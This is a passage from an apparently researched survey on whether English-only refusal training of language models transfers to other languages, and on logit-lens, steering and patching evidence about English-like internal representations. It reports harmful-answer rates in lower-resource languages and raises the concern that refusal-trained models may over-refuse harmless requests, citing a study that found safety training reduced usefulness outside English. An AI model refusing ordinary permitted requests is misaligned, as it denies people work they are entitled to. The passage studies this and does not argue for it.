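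Uneven data quality could explain some of this. When a researcher checked 100 pairs per language, the supposedly harmful answer was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs and only 63 of the Latvian ones. But the French figure was also 63, and French was still the second-best source.

Some of the success may come from switching languages. The French-trained model gave harmful answers to between 1% and 7% of requests in the lower-resource languages, but it replied in the right language at most 25% of the time. The Italian-trained model replied in the right language at least 71% of the time and gave between 8% and 26% harmful answers. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the Latvian-trained model often switched languages and was still unsafe. Still, these results suggest that small models refuse more easily when they can reply in a different language from the request.

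English may not have the same advantage for other skills. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies reinforcement learning outside safety. Models trained in one language also improved strongly in others, but training in English often did not transfer best. For two Qwen models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese.

### Other explanations for the result

The balanced set contains 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so its advantage in the 70B model could come from the amount of data rather than the languages. Training on the six higher-resource languages used six times as much data as English-only training, yet 5.18% of answers in the lower-resource group were still harmful. Adding the other six languages doubled the data and reduced this to 0.77%. More data probably helps, but examples in the target languages seem to help too. A run on 2,889 pairs spread across all 12 languages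 would separate the two effects better.

The English-only training may also have mostly restored behaviour the models had already learned. Meta had trained both models to refuse, and removing one direction may not erase all of that training. The results may therefore overstate how well English-only training would work on a model that has never learned to refuse. However, restoration cannot fully explain the 8B result, because after English-only training the model gave harmful answers in the lower-resource languages far less often than Meta's original did (3.29% against 18.49%). The 70B model did not return to its original level of 4.42%.

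The study didn't measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests. Every training request was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so a model could do well by refusing everything. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a public 8B model trained on RefusEU gave no harmful answers to MultiJail requests in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, none of which is in RefusEU. That could mean that the training transferred extremely well or that the model refuses too much. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that look dangerous, and found that the training made answers less useful in most of the other languages tested than in English.

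Slovenian and Latvian are lower-resource only by European standards. Both are official EU languages with plenty of professionally written text, so RefusEU can't show whether English-only refusal training would work in a language with much less text, such as Hausa.

### A newer test with Bengali and Swahili

Miao and colleagues compared English-only training with training on English and other languages in two more models. They updated less than 1% of the parameters, choosing those that seemed most important for refusal. One of their tests, AdvBench-x, consists of harmful English requests translated into other languages. The average over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili gives these shares of harmful answers, in per cent:

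| Model | Before training | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.80 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.79 | 5.88 | 1.82 |

English-only training removed about 70% of the harmful answers in Gemma and 74% in Qwen, and adding other languages removed most of the rest. On MultiJail, 3.87% of Gemma's answers and 23.39% of Qwen's were still harmful after English-only training, compared with 2.29% and 8.29% after mixed-language training. Both models had kept their original safety training, and one gave few harmful answers to begin with. Choosing parameters for their role in refusal may also have made transfer easier than in ordinary training. Still, the results from these two small models, which cover a wider range of languages, support the RefusEU finding from the 70B model.

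### Earlier evidence for strong transfer

Strong transfer from English first appeared in work on toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each, and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. This share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The drop was smaller in the larger models, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of those models' parameters.

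A small set of neurons probably explains why English DPO reduces toxicity in other languages in mGPT. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, the units that detect patterns in each layer, 36 promoted toxic words in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO had a similar effect because it made the same neurons less active in every language.

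The benefit still varied between languages. Li and colleagues took 200 prompts that existed in every language and checked how often a prompt's hidden state was closest to that of its English translation. The more often this happened, the more English training reduced toxicity (a correlation of 0.73). Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, benefited least. The study included no low-resource languages because the toxicity scorer didn't support them.

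Reward models also transfer across languages, at least for general quality. Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's answers to the original's more than 70% of the time. English was most often the best source language. Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language, perhaps because the chat model couldn't exploit the reward model's biases towards particular words.

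A reward model trained in English doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful in other languages. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), English-trained reward models picked the answer that people preferred in 57% to 68% of Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *CroCo* (2026) found that using an English-only reward model to choose pairs for DPO still improved results in most languages. It attributes this to DPO needing only the right order of two answers in the same language, so it doesn't matter if the reward model scores all Thai answers too low. None of this work tested refusal, where a reward model would also have to recognise that a request is harmful.

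### Earlier evidence that pretraining is the bottleneck

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the most pessimistic result. The team started from Llama 2 7B before any safety training and translated safety examples into five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Igbo. After training on equal amounts of data in every language, the rate of harmful responses fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource group, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource group. Training on a single low-resource language helped in neither group.

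Shen and colleagues argue that the cause must lie in pretraining, since the safety data was balanced, and that a model with little exposure to Igbo can't learn much from Igbo safety examples. Their reward model's results support this. Although it was trained on translated comparisons in all the languages, it picked the better answer in only 49.4% of low-resource cases, no better than guessing.

The harmful rate covers only relevant replies, which after training made up just 28.2% of replies in low-resource languages and 37.8% in high-resource ones. For every 100 harmful requests, the model gave roughly 20 harmful replies and 8 refusals in low-resource languages, and 22 and 16 in high-resource ones. So it refused less often in low-resource languages but did not give harmful replies more often. Poor translations are another possible cause of the difference, since the same software translated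 the training examples and the test requests.

A more direct test gave the pretraining argument only weak support. The researchers repeated the experiment with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them didn't change. The extra pretraining may have been too small to make much difference, but the result doesn't show that more text in a language closes the gap.

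### Why transfer varies so much

The older studies suggest that reducing toxicity transfers well and refusal does not. A plausible reason is that a model can avoid toxic text by suppressing a few neurons that promote similar words in many languages, but to refuse, it has to recognise a harmful request and then write a different kind of answer. RefusEU, however, suggests that the type of task matters less. English-only training cut the 8B model's harmful answers on the refusal test by 94% in the lower-resource languages, and its toxic output on a separate test, RTP-LX, by 97%.

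Similarity between languages also has a limited effect. In the single-language runs, the Slovak-trained model gave 4.6% harmful answers in Czech but 17.1% in Slovenian, a more distant relative. Yet in Latvian, the model trained on Lithuanian, Latvian's closest living relative, gave 13.8% harmful answers, while the English-trained model gave 6.2%. With enough training languages, it may not be necessary to include a close relative of the target language. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models in 44 languages, including English, and tested them in 16 others. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the new languages, close to the 2.0% in the training languages. In Basque, which has no known living relatives, it fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

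Pretraining coverage seems to matter more. Training on Latvian alone cut the RefusEU model's harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, whereas single-language training had no effect in low-resource languages in Llama 2. The models and methods also differ, but a model seems to need some command of a language before safety training can work in it. Among the 16 new languages in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, Llama's rate of harmful answers was highest in Zulu (6.4%), even though the training included Swahili, a related language.

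Including safety examples in a language doesn't guarantee safer answers in that language either. Neuwinger and colleagues included Amharic in the safety training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. One possible reason is that the original model could hardly answer in Amharic, and the training taught it to answer more requests without teaching it which ones to refuse.

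## What is the evidence that multilingual models work in English internally?

When a model such as Llama 2 processes French or Chinese text, the hidden states in its middle layers often resemble English words, and only the last layers produce a word in the right language. Researchers have also changed what models write in other languages by adding directions computed from English sentences to their hidden states. The resemblance to English is stronger in models trained mostly on English text than in more multilingual ones. If models represent the meaning of a text in a space close to English, that would help explain why English refusal training changes behaviour in languages it never included.

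### How the logit lens works

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It borrows the step by which a model chooses its next token. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state h with a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of h with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. The model then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

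P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σ exp(uₛ · h)

Here uₜ is the row for token t, and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

Hidden states have the same number of dimensions in every layer, so a researcher can take one from a middle layer, rescale it as the model does at the end, and put it into this formula. The result shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens: "flower", with the row (2,0), and 花, the Chinese word for flower, with the row (0,2). A middle-layer state of (2,1) gives scores of 4 and 2, so the lens gives "flower" a probability of about 88%. If the remaining layers move the state to (1,3), the scores become 2 and 6, and 花 gets about 98%.

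### From "fleur" to 花 by way of "flower"

Something like this happens in Llama 2. Wendler and colleagues tested whether it has a pivot language, an intermediate language that carries meaning between input and output. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. The smallest Llama 2 model correctly answers 花, but in its middle layers the lens gives "flower", even though the prompt contains no English.

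To measure this over many prompts, they needed answers that were obvious and belonged to only one language. Many tokens are shared between languages, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. So they searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, and found 139, mostly nouns. For these words, the probability of each language at a given layer is the probability of the token in that language. They also ran the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

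Wendler and colleagues gave three tasks to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. In the translation task, the models translated a word, as in the "fleur" example. In the repetition task, they copied a word in the same language. In the cloze task, they filled in a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for something people use to play soccer and basketball.

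In the translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes showed the same pattern. Neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the probability of the Chinese word overtook it and spiked in the last five layers.

For the largest model translating into Chinese, they divided the process into three phases:

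| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

An uncertainty of 14 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, half of Llama 2's vocabulary. At 1 to 2 bits, the choice is among two to four tokens, so the lens shows a fairly definite answer by the time English leads.

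The pattern was weaker in the repetition task, where the model only had to copy a word. For Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, or even faster. In the other languages English still rose first, but less clearly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is part of the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were. A model may rely less on English when it has a single token for the foreign word.

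### A concept space close to English

Wendler and colleagues reject the idea that Llama 2 translates a prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back, partly because the lens shows only some of what a hidden state contains. Any part of the state at right angles to all the token rows adds nothing to the lens's scores, but later layers can still use it.

They measured how closely a hidden state lines up with the token rows, and called this its token energy, E:

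E² = average of cos²(h, uₜ) / average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ)

The cosine is 1 or −1 when two lists of numbers lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The top average covers all tokens t, and the bottom one covers all pairs of tokens. E is 100% if a hidden state lines up with the token rows as well as the rows line up with one another. In the largest model, E stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% just when Chinese replaced English.

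Even when English is the most probable language, much of the hidden state has little to do with the next word. That part may encode context or which language to answer in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model converts everything into English words and then works only from those.

Wendler and colleagues propose instead that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space". The early layers build up the meaning of the input, the middle layers represent the concept to express, and the last layers turn it into a word in the target language. English words lie closest to the concepts because the model saw so much English in training. In their view, English can still count as a pivot, but for meaning rather than vocabulary.

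This account fits the measurements, but the experiments don't establish it. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the concept space. Their tasks were also very simple. The results come from two 2023 models, Llama 2 and, in a smaller check, Mistral 7B, which behaved the same way.

### Whole sentences in newer models

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested four larger open models writing freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each model generated 720 sentences. For each word, they collected the English words that the lens decoded from the model's layers and asked GPT-4o whether any was an exact translation or a close synonym. If so, they counted the word as routed through English. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

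When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its layers contained "water", "lake" and "sun" for "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English counterparts for the grammatical words "du" and "le". More generally, nouns and verbs often went through English, but in Llama and Aya 23, words such as prepositions and determiners rarely did. One likely reason is that grammatical words depend on the sentence the model is building in the target language. French "du", for example, has no fixed English equivalent.

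The share of words that went through English also varied between models. These are the figures from *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, in per cent, with the number of languages that each model officially supports:

| Model | Languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
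| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

The ranking suggests that more multilingual training leads to less routing through English. But that doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, which are major training languages for both. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations. Size can't be the whole explanation either, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and used English less.

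Shared spellings inflate some of the figures. "Water" is the same word in Dutch and English, so the lens can't show which language it belongs to. But spelling can't explain the Mandarin results, which range from 41% to 71%. A bigger weakness is that the measure only records whether an English equivalent appears in the layers, not whether the model needed it to produce the Dutch or Mandarin word.

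### Why steering is stronger evidence

Researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the model's middle layers, which the model itself never does. A hidden state could therefore resemble "flower" as a side effect of training on so much English, without the resemblance affecting later layers. Steering can test whether it affects them.

Schut and colleagues steered the same four models towards particular topics. To make a topic vector for "love", they took the hidden states for sentences about love and subtracted those for sentences about hate. For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", they subtracted the hidden states for a general set of sentences. The models then continued open-ended prompts such as "She took a", which could be followed by "bus" or "walk". A second vector, such as Dutch minus English, pushed the model to write in the desired language. Steering counted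 as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the model didn't stutter or become incoherent.

Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than those from other languages, including the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were neutral between languages, the vector's original language should make no difference. They conclude that the models choose the important words in a space close to English, which goes further than Wendler and colleagues' account of abstract concepts with an English bias.

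They offer two ways to reconcile the accounts. A model may encode a concept in several ways but use only some of them when it writes. Alternatively, the accounts may differ because a prompt with a single correct word tests something different from open-ended writing.

Their other results suggest that much of the space is shared. Topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. They also blended the hidden states for the same question about a capital city in two languages. If the state for "the capital of Canada" consists of one part for Ottawa and another for the language of the question, a mixture of the English and Dutch states should keep the Ottawa part intact. With the blended states, the models answered about as accurately as they did in the two languages separately, but they were most likely to answer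 in English.

### What steering leaves open

The success of English vectors has at least one other explanation. Models are trained on far more English text, so English examples may give a less noisy estimate of a language-neutral direction, and a less noisy estimate would steer better. Tokenization may add to this advantage, since Llama 3.1 splits the target words in this experiment into an average of 1.4 tokens in English and 2.1 in Dutch.

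Steering is also artificial. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that adding a large vector can produce hidden states that would never occur in normal use. Successful steering shows that the later layers can respond to a direction, but they may not ordinarily rely on it. The reported results are also for the best layers, and only about 20% to 40% of layers allowed successful steering.

Other experiments show less of an advantage for English. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered the sentiment of Llama 3's continuations of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings. They subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good", using either the English words or their equivalents in the language of the text, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones, usually with little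 loss of fluency. This is good evidence that the languages share a direction for sentiment that affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that English has a special role.

Experiments on newer models support the same conclusion. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), Liu, Zhan and colleagues steered two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm. They made steering vectors in six languages by comparing figurative sentences with plain image captions, then asked the models to continue other captions. Across 408 combinations of model, language pair and figure of speech, a vector from another language raised the share of figurative continuations from 12.1% to 20.4%.

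English vectors weren't even the best for English text. When Qwen3 8B continued English captions, the figurative share was:

| Vector added | Figurative share, in per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| English | 21.9 |
| One other language at a time, averaged | 26.0 |
| Mean of the other languages' vectors | 29.8 |
| English, without the part shared with that mean | 8.6 |

Most of the English vector's effect therefore came from the part it shared with other languages. The vectors may also capture differences in genre or wording between the figurative sentences and the captions, so the exact ranking of languages may not be reliable.

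The Bengali results in this experiment were unusual. For Qwen3 8B, vectors from Bengali examples raised the figurative share in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages had almost no effect on its Bengali writing. The model also had trouble writing figurative Bengali when Liu and colleagues asked for it directly. A language can thus provide a useful vector even if the model can't make much use of it when writing in that language.

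### How the pattern changes with training

If the middle layers favour English because of the training data, a model trained on different data should favour another language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared Llama 2 with two models for Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 further pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. All three models had 13 billion parameters.

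When the models produced Japanese, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp's. Internally, LLM-jp favoured Japanese over English when writing Chinese, and English over Japanese when writing French. It seems to use whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* reports a similar reversal on ordinary text from Wikipedia. The middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 were closer to English when the models processed Chinese text, while the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese when it processed English text. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear internal language. The lens mostly gave symbols with no obvious meaning, but Wu and colleagues found that English sentences and their Chinese translations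 had similar hidden states in BLOOM's middle layers.

An English-centred internal space could bring in American assumptions as well as English words. Zhong and colleagues provide an illustration, though it is only one question. They asked the three models, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year begins in. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools usually start. The correct answer appeared only in its later layers. The wrong answer appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's.

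Aya 23's developers designed it for 23 languages, so it is a useful test of more balanced training. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to its 8-billion-parameter version, Llama 3.1 8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2, using 54 translation tasks covering 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, became active in layers 20 to 27. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until Chinese appeared in the final layers.

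English was still the strongest language inside Aya, so balanced training seems to have weakened the English signal without removing it. In the English-to-Chinese translation example, the English signal could come partly from the prompt. Some of the Japanese signal could also be Chinese, since the two languages share many characters. Trinley and colleagues tried to limit this overlap but acknowledge that some probably remains.

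*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) avoids the problem with English prompts by using translation tasks in which English is neither the source nor the target. The lens gave English words a fairly high probability in Llama 2, a lower one in Aya 23 and a still lower one in Apertus, a more multilingual 8-billion-parameter model. In Apertus, words in the target language also became more probable than English ones at an earlier layer. Other methods found less English than the lens did in the same hidden states, so even these results may overstate the role of English.

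Bayazit and colleagues found little sign that the training after pretraining made models more English-centred. They had expected it to, since its examples are often less multilingual than the pretraining text. But the original models and their assistant versions differed much less than the models had changed during pretraining. The English bias therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining, before a model learns to refuse requests.

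### The gap in the evidence for refusal

None of these lens experiments includes Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba. They show how models process languages in which they perform reasonably well, but not the languages in which they perform poorly, where refusal fails most often.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a language's closeness to English inside a model affects how well the model performs in that language. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that a model performs better in a language when its middle layers send that language's tokens to largely the same experts as English tokens. This correlation could mean that access to the parts of the model used for English improves performance. It could also arise because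 more training text in a language both improves performance and makes its routing more similar to that of English.

Schut and colleagues counted vulgar words in the lens output for Llama 3.1 70B and found a possible link to safety training. The frequency was 18.4% for Dutch, 11.3% for French, 8.1% for German and 6.3% for English. Meta had given the model safety training in English, French and German but not in Dutch, so Schut and colleagues suggest that safety training may need to cover each language separately. The result for Mandarin weakens this explanation, because its frequency was only 7.2% even though it wasn't a safety-trained language either. Vulgar words in the middle layers also don't necessarily appear in the answer.

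## Is the shared internal space English, or neutral between languages?

English training text shapes the shared space, but the space does not seem to be inherently English. Small models trained without any English also develop a shared space in their middle layers. In models trained mostly on English, the space lies closer to English words than to those of other languages, and some languages connect to it better than others. How English the space looks also depends on the method used to examine it, since two methods can produce different results for the same hidden state.

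### Three accounts and what they predict

On an English-centred account, the middle layers work in something close to English. On a neutral account, they represent concepts in a form that isn't specific to any language. On a separate-languages account, each language has its own region of the hidden-state space, and the model moves between them through links it has learned for each pair of languages.

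A model could translate well on any of these accounts, so good translations can't settle the matter. These tests are more useful:

| Test | English-centred | Neutral | Separate languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average a concept's hidden states over several languages | The concept survives, because every state is already close to English | The concept survives | The result is a muddle |
| Train a model without English | No shared space, or one centred on another language | A shared space | No shared space |
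| Read the middle layers as words | English | No consistent language | The language of the text |

A real model could also be a mixture, for example using the same set of concepts for all languages but a different process for each language to reach them.

### Swapping hidden states between prompts

The averaging test comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other and see how the output changes. In one example, the first prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the second asks it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, at one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts. The answer depended on the layer:

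| Layer | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book | Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, swapping the last token's hidden state changed the output language but not the concept. By those layers, the hidden state therefore contained the language but not yet the concept. When Dumas and colleagues instead replaced the hidden states of the word "lemon", the model kept the language but changed the concept, giving the Chinese word for "book".

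These swaps don't rule out separate representations of a concept in each language, because a model could produce the same results if it had learned a link from every input language to every output language. So Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

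Suppose, as in Schut and colleagues' blending experiment, that a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. If "book" is (4,2) in German and (4,−2) in Dutch, the average is (4,0), which keeps the concept part and cancels the language parts. Averaging hidden states from several languages made the correct Chinese word more probable than using a hidden state from a single prompt, which would be surprising if concept and language were inseparable. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from reducing noise. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, also improved.

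This is strong evidence that the model doesn't keep languages fully separate, at least for simple words. But it doesn't show which of the other two accounts is right, because averaging would work just as well if the model turned the German, Dutch and Spanish words for "book" into nearly the same English-like state. The concepts were also ones that most languages have a word for. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

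Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Its researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that they could match to a meaning. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and for being an opposite became active each time. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models shared more features between languages, so experiments on small models may understate how much the leading ones share.

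### Does a shared space need English?

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu and colleagues propose that a language model uses one shared space for all languages. They also propose that the hidden states in this space lie near words in the model's dominant language, such as English, so researchers can partly read the space in that language. They say that the dominant language "scaffolds" the space. The hypothesis takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain stores meaning and connects to separate areas for sight, hearing and other senses.

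A model can have a shared internal space that is not based on English. BLOOM seems to be an example, since it has a shared space but no clear internal language.

Wu and colleagues also found that a model's hidden states can be close to English words when the input isn't in any language. They gave LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, plain red, green, blue or black images. In some middle layers, the word closest to an image's hidden states was the correct English colour name more than 20% of the time. The images contained no words to translate. Closeness to an English word may therefore mean only that the word lies nearest to a concept in the model's internal space, not that the model is translating.

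A more direct way to find out whether a shared space needs English is to train a model without it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, with the rest split equally among the other four languages. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of those four, with no English. All five used a vocabulary built from equal amounts of text in the five languages, so that differences between the models would reflect the training text and not how they split words.

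Harrasse and colleagues then trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to break down each model's internal activity into features. For each feature, they took the 100 short passages that activated it most strongly and calculated how evenly these were spread over the languages. If p is the share of passages in a given language, the feature's score is

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

where the sum runs over the five languages. The top of the fraction is the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Dividing by log 5 puts the score between 0 and 1. For example:

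| Passages that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 Arabic | 0 |
| 50 French, 50 German | 0.43 |
| 80 English, 5 in each other language | 0.48 |
| 20 in each language | 1 |

A high score means a feature responds about equally to many languages. The score doesn't show which language a feature favours, and the two middle rows have similar scores even though their features behave quite differently.

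Harrasse and colleagues scored each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Its four languages had equal shares, so a shared space doesn't seem to require any dominant language.

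These models are tiny by current standards, with about 178 million parameters, although the researchers saw a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They also trained even smaller models, with four layers, on translated children's stories, and every layer in those had a similar score. The measure is also imperfect, because a feature that is active in five languages doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in each, and some features in the earliest layers respond to unrelated tokens.

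### A space that English has shaped

English can influence a shared space without being the reason it exists. For example, Harrasse and colleagues gave models the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic version of the prompt didn't activate a cluster of features for men and women, and the model gave the wrong answer. When they added the cluster's activity to the Arabic run, the model answered correctly, so its later layers could use the concept in Arabic. In the model trained on 50% English, the Arabic prompt activated the cluster without this intervention.

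Part of the problem was tokenization. Even the balanced vocabulary often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its first few layers to reassemble them. This left fewer layers for reaching the shared concepts. More Arabic training text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because it also depends on how the vocabulary splits words.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from about 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text rose from 20% to 90%. These figures are hard to interpret as evidence that English pulls other languages towards it. By the published definition, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its passages were in each, so overlap should be very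 rare. The figures probably come from some other calculation.

If languages share an internal space only because of English, removing English from the training text should also break up the sharing between Arabic and Chinese. If English has only shaped the space, removing it should leave the sharing in place but change which languages have good access to it. The results from small models fit the second prediction better. None of the published work covered here repeats the experiment on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so large models may behave differently.

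### How two probes can disagree about one hidden state

How English the space is in a larger model is hard to measure. Bayazit and colleagues compared several probes on the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. A probe estimates a property of a hidden state, in this case its language.

Decoding probes turn the hidden state into words and identify their language. The simplest is the logit lens. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make middle-layer states look more like final-layer states before decoding.

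The geometry probe uses hidden states instead of words. To build it, Bayazit and colleagues ran sentences in each language through the language model, then used a Gaussian mixture model to describe each language's hidden states at a given layer as a bell-shaped cloud of points. For a new hidden state, the probe gives the probability that it belongs to each cloud.

The logit lens and the geometry probe can disagree. Suppose that Turkish sentences have hidden states around (3,4) and English ones around (3,−4), and that the table that converts hidden states into words has two rows, (1,0) for "flower" and (0.5,0) for its Turkish translation, "çiçek". A hidden state of (3,3) then scores 3 for "flower" and 1.5 for "çiçek", so the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of about 82%. But the state is 1 unit from the centre of the Turkish states and 7 units from the centre of the English ones, so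 the geometry probe classifies it as Turkish.

Both probes work. The lens depends on the first number, which affects the next word, and the geometry probe depends on the second, which marks the language of the input.

Bayazit and colleagues found disagreements of this kind in real models, using 882 test questions in ten non-English languages. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometry probe did, while the geometry probe gave more to the language of the question. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models, both probes showed little English. The tuned lens also showed less English than the logit lens, but this may be partly because its correction pushes middle-layer states towards the model's final output.

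The geometry probe also showed languages mixing in earlier layers, whereas the decoding probes' results generally changed later. In Llama 2 and Aya 23, the geometry probe's confidence in identifying a single language fell soon after the first layers and rose again from the middle layers onward. In OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the languages' clouds of hidden states stayed distinct in almost every layer. Distinct clouds don't necessarily mean that the model represents concepts separately in each language, because a hidden state can carry both a clear mark of its language and a shared concept, as in the sum that Dumas and colleagues describe.

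These probes are also poorly suited to detecting a neutral state. The lens can only produce tokens from the vocabulary, most of which belong to some language, and the geometry probe must divide its probability among the languages it was built for. A neutral state could show up only indirectly, as an even spread over languages or as symbols without a clear meaning. The symbols Wu and colleagues saw in BLOOM may be an example.

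Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which probe is most accurate, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't test very low-resource languages. Their results still make a claim such as "Llama works in English" hard to defend without naming the method behind it.

### When the model settles on a language

Patching experiments can show at which layer a language starts to affect the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence translated in the successful direction, so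 it had the right output language but the wrong content.
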